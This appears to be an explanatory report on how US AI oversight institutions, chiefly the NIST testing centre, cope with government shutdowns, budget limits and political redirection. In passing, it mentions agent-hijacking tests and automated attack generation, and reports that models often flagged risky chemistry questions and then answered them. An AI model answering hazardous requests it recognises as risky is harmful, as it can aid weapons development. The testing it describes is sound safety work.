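# How AI oversight institutions keep working through funding lapses and political disruption

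## What AI oversight institutions do and what can interrupt them

AI oversight institutions are public bodies that test advanced AI models, write technical standards for them, respond when something goes wrong and, in some places, enforce the law against developers. The specialised ones are new. The United Kingdom and the United States launched theirs in November 2023, and the European Union's followed in 2024. Several have small staffs and little legal protection, so a budget dispute or a change of minister can stop even unrelated work.

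In the United States, the main testing body is a small office in the Commerce Department. It has had three names in three years, so this section calls it the US centre. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement laboratory more than 120 years old. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, handles computer security emergencies and warns the public about software flaws.

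The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government's main office for frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, but it has no direct regulatory powers, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has direct regulatory powers and supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Some American states have given AI duties to existing offices. In California, for example, frontier developers report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office.

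### Four functions and what they need

Model evaluation is structured testing for dangerous capabilities, weaknesses or unwanted behaviour. The simplest tool is a benchmark, a standardised set of questions. DualChem, which the company Scale AI built with the US centre, has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on it, and that typical accuracy was about 50%, with the best near 67%. Models often flagged a question as risky and then answered it anyway.

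Other tests need more infrastructure. To study agent hijacking, in which hostile text in a file or message takes control of an AI system acting for a user, the US centre built a replica of Google's office software and filled it with thousands of invented but realistic files. It also runs a system that keeps evolving new attacks on a model and measures how much effort a successful one takes, as NIST (2026) reported in a March slide deck. All of this needs continued work after it is built. Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's government relations, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so a government needs to keep writing questions that no model has seen.

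Standards work is slower and mostly public. Staff draft guidance, invite comments, read them, revise the text and take the result to international standards bodies. A request for information on the security of AI agents drew about 400 submissions. By December 2026, NIST was inviting comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the help a model gives someone beyond what that person already knows. The comment period was set to close on 22 February 2027.

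Incident response means receiving, verifying, coordinating and resolving reports of serious harm or security failure. When a report arrives, somebody has to be on duty who knows whom to call at the developer. The US centre mainly contributes advice and coordination. It has issued practices for incident readiness during training and evaluation, and it chairs TRAINS, a taskforce of national security agencies that includes CISA. A 2026 executive order also sets up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*.

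The US centre has no enforcement power, so it cannot make a developer hand over information, change a product or pay a penalty. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre had apparently tested the technology days before, but Transformer concluded that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the outcome.

The functions draw on the same six resources in very different amounts.

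| Weekly need | Model evaluation | Standards | Incident response | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist staff | AI engineers; cyber, chemistry and biology experts | Measurement scientists, drafters, delegates to standards bodies | Security analysts on call | Investigators and lawyers with technical advisers |
| Computing power | Heavy, for every round of tests | Light | Enough to reproduce a failure | Light, unless the office runs its own tests |
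| Access to models | Before release, often with safeguards off | Helpful for trying out methods | The affected version, plus the developer's records | Through legal demands |
| Security clearances | For classified weapons and cyber tests | Seldom | Where intelligence agencies hold the evidence | In some cases |
| Legal authority | The developer's consent is enough | Authority to issue voluntary guidance | Authority to receive and share confidential reports | A statute with powers and penalties |
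| A way to publish or warn | Private feedback and public reports | Public drafts and comment periods | Fast alerts | Published decisions and court filings |

Evaluation depends on more things that can be lost than any other oversight function, and staff are the hardest of them to replace. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes six small teams at the centre, covering agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment and partnerships. Employees must be US citizens and work in person in Washington or San Francisco. At the end of September 2026, no team was hiring.

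### Three names and one parent

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023 (Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). Its task was to evaluate advanced models and develop guidance on their safety.

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it new instructions. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists duties that include testing for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, assessing foreign models, and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. However, MeriTalk reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who wants to establish the centre in statute, told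 a House hearing that the two versions had "many of the same functions".

The third name followed an executive order of 29 September 2026. President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" while leaving the legal definition unchanged, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The centre's careers page, which NIST updated the next day, uses the new name, Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The duties changed little this time. The list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* matches the one from June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

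NIST defines the centre as "a research unit reporting directly to the NIST Director", who answers to the commerce secretary, who answers to the president. In November 2026 the head of NIST was also the centre's acting director. The Associated Press called the centre "an independent division of the Commerce Department" in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), but it is not independent in the usual Washington sense of a commission outside the departments, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission.

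In practice, the centre's reporting lines may be diverging from the official organisation chart. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Neither account describes the centre itself leaving NIST.

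### Testing by consent

The centre relies on developers' consent to test American models. The first agreements, made with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, promised access to major new models before and after public release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). They were memoranda of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described as "non-legally binding".

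Under a memorandum, the developer gives evaluators privileged access and waives its terms of service, which would otherwise forbid them to bypass a model's safeguards. The two sides then share results in confidence, so that the developer can fix weaknesses and the evaluators can improve their methods. Research agreements with outside groups, including Scale, the evaluator METR and the research organisation RAND, supply private tests and data.

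In May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets evaluators see capabilities the safeguards would otherwise block. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, where staff need clearances.

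A developer can decline to renew a voluntary agreement, or release a model before the tests finish, without breaking the law. The terms also change with politics. NIST said it had renegotiated earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Later in May, the department removed a description of the three new agreements from its website without explanation, Transformer reported, although two people familiar with the centre said its testing continued. Voluntary agreements help continuity because they need no new law and can start quickly, but they depend heavily on the centre having staff available to respond.

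### Five kinds of disruption

A funding lapse is the least selective interruption. When Congress passes neither an annual appropriation nor a stopgap, an agency that depends on annual funding loses its legal authority to spend. It must then furlough (place on temporary unpaid leave) everyone whose work the law does not allow to continue. Managers have little freedom to protect a promising project. But the lapse is public, and the office still has its mandate and agreements when funding resumes.

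A budget cut takes effect slowly and lets managers choose what to cut. The office stays open, but it may buy less computing time or leave a post empty. Work with an outside deadline, such as testing a model before its release, is likely to survive longer than work nobody is waiting for, such as writing next year's tests. A flat budget can have the same effect when the number of models keeps growing.

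Losing staff can do as much harm as losing funding. On a small team, one resignation may remove the only specialist who can judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen would work in a laboratory. When the top post is vacant, tests can continue, but nobody in the office has the standing to negotiate a new agreement or defend its findings before the secretary.

New instructions can redirect an oversight institution's work without changing its budget or staff. They cost nothing and can take effect in a day. As a small example, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Outsiders can find changes to a published guide by comparing editions, but it is much harder for them to notice that an institution didn't run a test or withheld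 a report.

Abolishing an institution may also end its agreements and working relationships. The US centre survived the change of administration in 2025, but no statute establishes it, and it has relied on political support for protection. Obernolte argued that it is unhealthy for each new administration to start an agency from nothing, as abolishing and replacing the centre would require.

One of these disruptions can cause another. A funding cut can lead to resignations, and new instructions can lead staff who cared about the old ones to leave. Distinguishing them still matters because they need different remedies. A cash reserve, for example, helps an institution through a funding lapse but not when it is ordered to keep quiet.

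In June 2026, for example, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The office stayed open and, according to Transformer, continued testing, so a count of open and closed offices would not have shown the change. The halt to public reporting was only partial, as NIST still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June.

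### Why a few weeks matter

Developers now release major models every few weeks, so an interruption that would barely affect bridge inspections can last through an entire release. The centre carried out more than 40 evaluations between the first agreements in August 2024 and May 2026, or about two a month, so a six-week closure would displace about three.

Some of that work can wait, but testing a model before its release cannot. Evaluators who return after a lapse can still test a public model and may find serious flaws, but the developer will have missed the chance to fix them before release, and someone may already have exploited them. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer has no duty to hold the model back until the office reopens. If the model's weights (the numbers that make it run) are free to download, a late finding is even less useful because nobody can recall the copies.

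Preparing tests takes longer. Scale and the centre announced their partnership in February 2025 and published the partnership's first benchmark, DualChem, twenty months later, in October 2026. An interruption to this work is not visible until a new model arrives and the test for it is not ready.

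## What must stop and what may continue in a US government shutdown

Congress funds most federal agencies through twelve appropriations bills a year. Most of that money is available for a single fiscal year, which starts on 1 October. If a bill is late, Congress can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap that usually keeps spending at the previous year's level. If it passes neither, funding lapses, and a group of laws called the Antideficiency Act requires the affected agencies to close most of their operations. These rules apply to the US centre (as part of NIST), CISA, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition regulator.

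### From a missed deadline to an empty office

An agency can use an expired appropriation to pay last year's debts, but not to take on new ones. The government owes employees for work as they do it, so letting them work creates a new debt. The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to create that debt before Congress has provided the money, "unless authorized by law". It also forbids them to accept voluntary services, so a manager may not accept an evaluator's offer to finish a test unpaid.

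The Congressional Research Service, which analyses law and policy for Congress, traces these rules to agencies that spent their budgets early, leaving Congress little choice but to pay. Some agencies got round their spending limits by pressuring staff to do extra "voluntary" work. Officials who break the rules today can be suspended or dismissed, and a wilful breach can bring up to two years in prison.

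For more than a century, agencies almost never closed under the Act. During a lapse they cut back on hiring and travel but kept working, and usually got approval from Congress afterwards. In 1980, the Attorney General and the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, each concluded that the law required agencies to stop working during a lapse. The Comptroller General thought that Congress did not want agencies to close, but could find no legal way to keep them open. That spring, the FTC apparently became the first agency to close in a budget dispute.

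A lapse saves little on salaries because, under the U.S. Code, staff receive back pay once Congress restores funding, whether or not they worked. This includes evaluators who were barred from doing evaluations during the lapse.

### Five reasons to keep someone at work

The White House Office of Management and Budget sets the shutdown rules in section 124 of its Circular A-11, *Agency Operations in the Absence of Appropriations* (2025). Each agency must keep a plan for funding lapses with the number of staff it would retain and the legal basis for retaining them. The first of the five permitted bases covers "exempt" work, which still has funding, and the other four cover "excepted" work, which the law allows even though funding has run out.

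The staff numbers below come from the Department of Commerce's *Plan for Orderly Shutdown Due to Lapse of Congressional Appropriations* (2023), which the department issued five weeks before the government announced the US centre. Commerce then expected to have 52,507 employees. Agencies may count the same person under more than one reason for keeping staff at work.

| Reason for keeping staff | Example | Commerce staff, 2023 |
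|---|---|---|
| Their pay comes from something other than annual appropriations | Offices that run semiconductor subsidies | 1,256 |
| A law expressly allows the work without an appropriation | Pentagon orders for fuel and medical supplies | 0 |
| A law implies that the work must continue | Finance staff who pay bills from before the lapse | 493 |
| The work serves the President's constitutional duties | Emergency export licences | 162 |
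| The work protects life or property | Weather warnings | 6,390 |

Most of the people Commerce planned to keep fell under the exception in the last row, which is narrower than its title suggests. In 1990 Congress added a sentence to exclude "ongoing, regular functions of government the suspension of which would not imminently threaten" life or property. A regular function therefore qualifies only if stopping it would create an imminent threat, as stopping weather forecasting would.

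The Justice Department applies the exception only to work with a "reasonable and articulable connection" to the safety of life or the protection of property. There must also be a reasonable likelihood that delaying the work would compromise that safety or protection "in some significant degree". The Comptroller General reads "property" to mean things the government owns or has responsibility for, which would leave out most private losses.

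Congress can change these rules. During the winter shutdown of 1995–96, it passed a law that treated every federal employee as an emergency worker for about six weeks. A more recent bill, the Prevent Government Shutdowns Act, would automatically renew funding two weeks at a time whenever Congress missed a deadline.

Until something like that passes, the agency head decides, after consulting the agency's lawyers, and submits the plan to the budget office for review. The plan must cover the first five days and describe what would change in a longer lapse. Agencies update their plans in August of odd-numbered years, and when a programme grows or its funding source changes. Once a lapse begins, they should do only what fits the plan and tell the budget office about any departure from it. An AI testing programme left out of the plan is therefore harder to keep running during a lapse.

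Under Commerce's 2023 procedures, staff come in for up to four hours on their next working day after funding lapses to cancel meetings, secure files and set out-of-office messages. After that, only people supporting excepted work may use the department's buildings, computers or remote connections, so a furloughed engineer can't log in from home to see whether a long test has crashed. Contracting officers also decide which outside work must stop. A contractor may continue if the job needs no daily supervision and no access to government systems, so an outside firm writing test questions would be more likely to continue than one working inside the centre's secure facilities.

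### What happened in October and November 2025

The longest full shutdown in US history ran from 1 October to 12 November 2025. Most accounts give its length as 43 days, counting both dates, while the Congressional Research Service counts 42 full days.

Commerce posted its shutdown plan on 29 September. The budget office had stopped collecting agencies' plans on a central White House page, according to Thorn Run Partners' *U.S. Federal Agency Shutdown Contingency Plans* (2025), so anyone who wanted to know which parts of AI oversight would continue had to check each agency's plan.

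NIST planned to keep 1,183 of its 3,426 employees, or 34.5%, during a shutdown, according to Friedman's *Shutdown plans* (2025). That was a larger share than in the Commerce Department as a whole, which expected to furlough about 81% of its staff, or 34,711 people, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Chips, Export Control Programs Continue as Government Shutters* (2025). But the number of staff kept is a poor measure of how much research NIST could do. Under the 2023 plan, the staff who stayed included those who monitored a research reactor, repaired buildings, kept the national time service running and administered semiconductor money.

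The 2025 plan stopped most NIST research but let the US centre, then called CAISI, continue some of its work. *What the government shutdown means for tech* (Axios, 2025) quotes the plan as saying that "certain activities" at the centre "funded through means other than annual appropriations may continue". Commerce based this permission on the source of the money, and did not argue there that testing AI models protects life or national security. The permission would last only as long as the money did, and it covered only the people and contracts that the money could lawfully pay for.

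The centre also could not count on money from elsewhere. In September the Office of Management and Budget (2025) had instructed agencies not to "repurpose" balances in their lapse plans or assume they could transfer funds, though it would consider exceptions case by case.

The plan allowed the centre to do some testing, but there is little evidence of whether it did any. NIST said in a website notice that it was not updating most pages, with exceptions for a laboratory accreditation programme, the semiconductor programme and the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known software flaws. People could still submit forms, but nobody would answer them. The Department of Commerce's list of critical work that would continue covered weather forecasting, patents and unspecified national security functions. Neither the notice nor the list mentions the centre. NIST also laid off some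 staff during the lapse, fewer than 40 according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025).

CISA also planned to keep about a third of its workforce. It froze its website on 30 September and warned visitors that it could not respond to inquiries until Congress restored funding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Government Shutdown to Slash Federal Cybersecurity Staff*. That is a serious loss for an agency that depends on outsiders to report problems, even if its emergency analysts keep working.

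Axios reported that the FTC went further and furloughed everyone except its remaining Republican commissioners and a few essential staff, which put deadlines in major antitrust cases in doubt. Enforcement may lose less from a short lapse than pre-release testing does, because an agency can usually resume an investigation after a few weeks with its legal powers intact. The harm is greater if the company continues the conduct under investigation.

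Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Contingency Plan for Periods of Lapsed Appropriations* (2025), the commissioners decide which functions are excepted and approve the lists of their own staff to retain once all available funds run out. The US centre has no such say, and its place in a lapse plan depends on Commerce.

### Two lapses in 2026, and perhaps a third

The 2026 funding lapses hit AI oversight unevenly because Congress had passed only some of the twelve appropriations bills. The first lapse lasted four days, from 31 January to 3 February, and affected about half of the federal departments. Vought (2026) told agency heads in *Status of Agency Operations* that the expired appropriations included those for Defense, for Homeland Security, and for Labor, Health and Education. NIST already had its funding for the year. A March slide deck by Szakal (2026), NIST's acting director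 for policy, programs and planning, shows the agency's 2026 budget as signed into law.

The second lapse affected only the Department of Homeland Security, but it lasted 76 days, from 14 February to 30 April. CISA was among the agencies whose funding returned when it ended (Lee 2026, *After 75 Days, the DHS Shutdown Is Over*). Across the three lapses, CISA went without a current annual appropriation on 123 of the 212 days between 1 October 2025 and 30 April 2026, and NIST went without one on 43.

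The second lapse also showed that the ban on repurposing money is partly a matter of policy. In April President Trump authorised Homeland Security to pay for its operations with money from a 2025 law that had given it more than $150 billion on top of its annual budget. McDaniel (2026) noted that this may have infringed Congress's constitutional power over spending. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said the department had no emergency funds left, and CBS News reported that the repurposed money for salaries would have lasted only days longer. During the 2025 lapse the administration had paid soldiers in a similar way, reportedly with military research funds. A small testing office would need as much political attention to get the same treatment.

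The current stopgap funding ends in days, on 11 December 2026, and without a new law some agencies would face their third lapse of the year, according to Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*. Congress has not finished the annual funding bills, so a lapse could affect both NIST and CISA, as the 2025 lapse did. Another stopgap looks more likely than a lapse. The White House has reportedly suggested funding through 31 March, and some Democrats prefer a date in February.

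The 11th of December is a Friday. Under the budget office's usual timetable, agencies would warn employees around the 9th, and most staff would come in on Monday the 14th to close their offices.

### Could testing an AI model count as excepted?

Under the 2025 plan, the US centre kept working on its non-annual funding. If that funding ran out, Commerce would need one of the other reasons for keeping evaluators at work. The most obvious candidate is the protection of life and property.

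Pre-release evaluation passes the first half of the Justice Department's test fairly easily, because a model that can help someone make a chemical weapon or break into a hospital's computers has an obvious connection to human safety. Imminence is harder to show. The centre has been completing about two evaluations a month, which looks very much like an ongoing, regular function. Most tests don't uncover an emergency, and the developer does its own testing and may be willing to wait. A lawyer at Commerce could reasonably conclude that delaying an average evaluation by a few weeks wouldn't endanger anyone.

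A particular evaluation could be different. Suppose the centre had found before the lapse that a model could break into widely used software without help, and the developer still planned to release it in ten days. Stopping the work would leave a specific danger unexamined until after release. If the software runs on federal networks, even the Comptroller General's narrow reading of "property" might cover the evaluation. This argument depends on an earlier finding, so it is least useful for untested models, where an evaluation would be most informative.

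The National Vulnerability Database is a limited precedent for continuing AI oversight work during a shutdown. The Department of Commerce (2018) listed the database among the services that would continue in a lapse, as did the department's 2019, 2021 and 2023 plans, and NIST's website notice confirms that it stayed excepted in 2025. Commerce has thus long treated a technical security service at NIST as too important to stop, even though the work is routine. But security teams consult the database daily to protect systems already in use, and a gap in it can leave those systems exposed at once. That makes it closer to a public warning service for dangerous AI models than to a laboratory measuring what a new model can do, and NIST has long put "most research" among the work that stops.

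National security is a more promising basis for continuing work, because work that continues on those grounds does not have to stop when leftover money runs out. Commerce's investigations into whether imports threaten national security, which can lead to tariffs, are a useful comparison. Under the 2023 plan, staff would have continued them with unspent money from earlier appropriations. In the 2025 plan, Commerce instead described them as "necessary work to address the effect of imported articles on national security", which Bloomberg Law's *Trump to Keep Tariff Probes Running Through Government Shutdown* (2025) called a "subtle shift".

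The 2023 plan already included an even closer comparison, a Commerce programme that reviews technology transactions and can prohibit those that pose undue risks to national security. The department classed the programme as necessary to the President's constitutional duties, reasoning that the risks exist "even during a lapse in appropriations". Similar reasoning could apply to testing frontier models for cyber and biological capabilities. The plan also excepted "certain programs protecting national security" within NIST's laboratories, and Commerce could try to include the centre's classified testing under that exception without waiting for a new law.

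Two differences weaken the analogy. First, the transaction reviewers can block a deal, but the centre can only advise. Second, when the Justice Department judges a claim about presidential duties, it considers how urgent and extensive the work is and whether other statutes support it. No statute establishes the centre, and a programme of testing every new model would be harder to defend than one urgent review.

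A third possibility is that another agency needs the centre's help. The executive branch has argued that if one agency may lawfully work through a lapse, another may do whatever work the first needs from it. The National Archives has used this argument to publish other agencies' documents. An intelligence or defence agency on the centre's testing taskforce could in principle request an evaluation on the same basis. But the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, rejected the Archives' use of the argument and found that the Archives had broken the Antideficiency Act.

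The auditors' objections have not always changed what agencies do. In 2021 they concluded that the tax authority had broken the Act by processing tax payments during a lapse. In 2025 the tax authority processed them again, relying on its longstanding position that this protected government property. So the commerce secretary and the budget office probably have as much influence as the text of the law over how much of the centre can stay open in practice. An administration that values model testing can find a respectable argument for continuing some of it, though the argument for sending all the staff home is stronger.

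The Commerce Department kept enforcing export controls during the 2025 funding lapse, and it has since used those controls to block AI models. In another lapse, it could block a model while the people best able to test it were on furlough.

### A live incident is an easier case

Responding to an AI system that is causing serious harm should usually qualify as excepted work. If an AI agent were attacking a water utility, the response would have a clear connection to human life, and delay would make the harm worse. Commerce's 2023 plan also allowed managers to recall furloughed staff when excepted work arose, so the centre would not need to keep its whole team on duty in case of an emergency.

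The exception covers only the emergency response. Staff could reproduce the attack, talk to the developer and help CISA warn potential victims. Once the attack was over, they would probably have to wait to write up lessons or redesign the centre's tests.

Someone also has to notice an incident before the agency can recall its specialists. During the 2025 lapse, NIST accepted forms that nobody would answer, and CISA told the public it could not respond to inquiries. A developer with an urgent but ambiguous report might send it to an unattended inbox. Keeping one qualified person on duty to read reports would cost very little, but the agency would need a legal basis for having that person work before any report arrived. It could argue that monitoring is part of the emergency function, as it is for weather forecasters, who are on duty before a storm arrives.

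### A model submitted on day 5

Suppose a developer has agreed to give the US centre 30 days to review each new model before release. It submits a model on 5 October 2025, the fifth day of that year's 43-day lapse.

If the review period keeps running while nobody is at work, it ends on 4 November. The lapse lasts until 12 November, and the evaluators return on the 13th, nine days too late. The developer has kept its side of the agreement and may release a model that the government has never examined.

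If the lapse doesn't count toward the 30 days, they begin on 13 November and end on 13 December, so the developer waits 69 days instead of 30. Other evaluations would also have built up, so even then 30 days could be tight. A competitor whose review finished in September could release its own model in the meantime, which gives the developer a strong reason to try to get out of a voluntary agreement.

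A small team paid from non-annual money might avoid both outcomes. It could start on 5 October and finish on time if it had computing power, access to the model and any cleared rooms it needed. But the team would be limited to people the available money could lawfully pay, who may not be the right mix of specialists. If the chemistry experts could not work, for example, the developer might get an evaluation that covered cyber risks but not chemical ones. The centre would need to state which tests it had not run, or readers could take the lack of chemical findings to mean that the model had passed those tests.

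Making the 30 days a legal duty would not by itself solve this. As the Congressional Research Service explains, a statute that orders an agency to do something does not authorise it to do so without money. Congress would have to provide funds that don't lapse or expressly allow the work to continue without them.

Deadlines don't necessarily stop during a shutdown. *Day 7 of the Government Shutdown*, by the law firm Wiley, describes how two boards that hear disputes over federal contracts handled them. The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals suspended filing deadlines in existing cases but still expected new appeals on time. The Civilian Board of Contract Appeals warned that a shutdown would not extend deadlines set by statute, and left other deadlines to each judge. These rules apply to companies' filings, so they don't settle what would happen to a government review of an AI model.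 But they suggest that a developer and the centre should specify in their agreement what happens to review deadlines in a shutdown, because otherwise each could plausibly argue for the interpretation that suits it.

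## How the source of money changes the risk

With money from outside the annual budget, a small testing team could have worked through the whole 43-day shutdown of 2025. But whoever supplies that money can usually reduce it, delay it or attach conditions. Funding that continues through a deadlock in Congress may give a company or an unsympathetic director more power over the work.

| Source of money | What interrupts it | Who gains influence |
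|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | A funding lapse, a cut, or a delay in releasing the money | Appropriations committees and the White House budget office |
| Multi-year money | The balance runs out, or Congress cancels it | Officials who decide how fast to spend it |
| Loan from a government fund | The award ends, or the office has to repay it | The fund's board |
| Fees or levies on industry | Fee income falls, the fee law expires, or spending the fees needs an annual vote | The companies that pay |
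| Central bank transfers | The director doesn't ask for the money, or Congress lowers the cap | The director, and whoever appoints the director |
| Automatic continuation | Little at first, but new work has to wait | Whoever prefers last year's budget |

### The US centre's budget

Congress gave the US centre up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. The figure comes from a joint explanatory statement, in which House and Senate negotiators describe how agencies should divide the money in an appropriations law. As Federal Budget IQ quotes it, the statement called for "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and "up to $10,000,000" to expand that work through the centre. Because the centre's share has a maximum but no minimum, NIST could spend only $5 million on it and still follow the statement.

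The centre also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for computer projects across the federal government. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's property and purchasing agency, announced the loan in July 2024, when the centre was still called the AI Safety Institute. In *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance*, GSA justified the loan mainly as a way to help agencies check AI systems before using them. According to Transformer, the centre is spending the loan over two years, which brings its funds for 2026 to about $15 million. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* records a $4.3 million transfer from GSA for "IT modernization" in 2025, which is probably the first instalment.

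The loan explains most of the difference between two press comparisons with Britain. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's, while Transformer wrote that UK AISI has "almost six times" the centre's funding. The Associated Press counted only the appropriation, so its ratio implies a British budget of about $80 million. If Transformer used its own $15 million figure, its ratio implies slightly less than $90 million, a similar amount.

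The loan supplied about a third of the centre's money in 2026, and nothing replaces it automatically. Any repayment would come out of later budgets. The fund releases money in stages and supervises each project throughout, so its board has some say over what the centre builds. The federal chief information officer, who works in the White House budget office, chairs the board. The fund's founding law barred it from starting new projects after December 2025 unless Congress extended the date, so the centre could not count on a second loan.

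### What Congress may provide for 2027

In April 2026 the administration asked Congress for a much larger centre. NIST's submission would add $16 million and 34 posts to a base of $11 million, for a total of $27 million. *NIST Budget Update*, a June slide deck by Gates and Szakal (2026), gives the total as $28 million. The extra $1 million is probably an adjustment, mostly for inflation, which the submission spreads across all of NIST's AI work but the slides count toward the centre.

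With the increase, NIST expected to publish eight evaluation reports on frontier models in 2027 and twelve in 2029, compared with four and five without it. The request set aside $5 million of the new money for research and for publishing evaluations. Two months later the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing such reports, so Congress was considering money for work the centre could no longer release.

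The same request would cut NIST's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million. About two-thirds of the drop comes from ending one-off projects that members of Congress had chosen, but the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) notes that all but two of NIST's budget programmes would receive less. The centre relies on NIST for buildings, lawyers and contracting staff, so it could get more money for testing but wait longer for help spending it.

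The House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed less, up to $15 million for 2027, and NIST would also have to use that money to run a grant programme for securing AI chips and verifying their location. The sum is 50% more than the 2026 appropriation. But if the loan has run out, $15 million only keeps the centre's total where it was, and the chip grants would leave less for testing.

A separate bill would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. The authorisation would permit the programme and suggest a sum, but the centre could spend only what Congress appropriated. If Congress passed the bill and then adopted the House committee's figure, the centre would have at most $15 million of the authorised $20 million.

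Agencies are working under a continuing resolution for now. Congress passed it a month before the fiscal year began, to avoid repeating the 2025 shutdown (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Planned funding increases have to wait until it ends on 11 December. At the 2026 rate of $10 million a year, the centre gets about $2 million for the resolution's 72 days, which makes it hard to sign a large contract for a year's computing power.

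Stopgaps usually also forbid agencies to start projects that had no money the year before, unless Congress writes in an exception, called an "anomaly". Trapnell reports that Senator Mike Rounds said the next stopgap might include some, but the White House requests Trapnell lists are for defence, a missile shield and wildfires. Without an exception, the centre could continue its existing tests but would probably have to postpone the chip grants and most of the 34 new posts. If Congress extends the stopgap to 31 March, as the White House has suggested, half the fiscal year will have passed by the time it expires. If the loan has also ended, the centre will have been operating on a third less money than in 2026, without anyone in Congress having voted for the cut.

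### What a reserve would cost

The centre could protect itself against a lapse fairly cheaply by keeping a reserve. At $15 million a year, it spends about $41,000 a day, so working through a 43-day lapse would cost about $1.8 million. A 60-day reserve would be about $2.5 million, and covering the 76 days that the Department of Homeland Security went without funding in 2026 would take $3.1 million. If the centre's budget grew to $27 million, it would need $4.4 million for a 60-day reserve.

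These sums are based on the centre spending evenly through the year, and they exclude the services it gets from the rest of NIST. A team that did only urgent evaluations would need less. The net cost to the government is also lower than it looks, because furloughed staff receive back pay anyway, and with a reserve the government gets some work for those salaries. If Congress later passes a full year's budget, the centre can refill the reserve with the money it didn't need during the lapse.

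NIST can carry over unspent money more easily than many agencies can. *H.R. 8845* (2026), the House's 2027 spending bill for the Commerce Department, makes NIST's research money available "until expended", so NIST doesn't lose what it hasn't spent by the end of the year. The same bill gives the Census Bureau one year to spend its money for current surveys and gives the department's telecommunications office two years to spend its money. Congress still votes on NIST's budget every year.

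NIST had money left when the 2025 shutdown began. Its budget submission shows that its research account carried $81 million into the fiscal year that started that day, enough to run the whole account for about 35 days at the previous year's rate of spending. NIST also planned to commit $70 million to AI work in 2026 against $56 million in new appropriations, which implies that about $14 million of the balance belonged to the AI programme. A $1.8 million reserve for the centre would have used about an eighth of that. The centre's problem was probably the lack of an earlier decision to set money aside for it, more than a shortage of cash.

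Several laws limit how such a reserve could work. NIST can spend money only for the purposes Congress allowed, and it must notify the appropriations committees before moving larger sums between programmes. The White House budget office must also approve the use of unspent balances each year. In 2025 it told agencies not to repurpose balances in their lapse plans, so NIST would need to label the reserve well before a shutdown.

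Holding money back can itself break the law. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, officials may defer spending only to prepare for contingencies, to capture savings, or where another law specifically allows it, and the President must report each deferral to Congress. A modest reserve for shutdowns fits the contingency exception reasonably well, but a large one could look like a refusal to carry out the programme. Congress could settle the matter with one sentence in an appropriations law reserving a stated sum for model evaluation during a lapse.

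Until then, the centre could pay some costs in advance. If it has already committed money to a contract for computing power or outside testing, the contractor can often continue during a lapse. These advance payments wouldn't cover the centre's own staff, though, and somebody has to interpret the results.

### When the executive withholds the money

A reserve is of little use if the White House won't release it. Withholding money that Congress has appropriated is known as impoundment. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets a President ask Congress to cancel funds and withhold them for up to 45 days of congressional session while Congress considers the request. If Congress doesn't agree, the President must release them. The Government Accountability Office monitors compliance and can sue.

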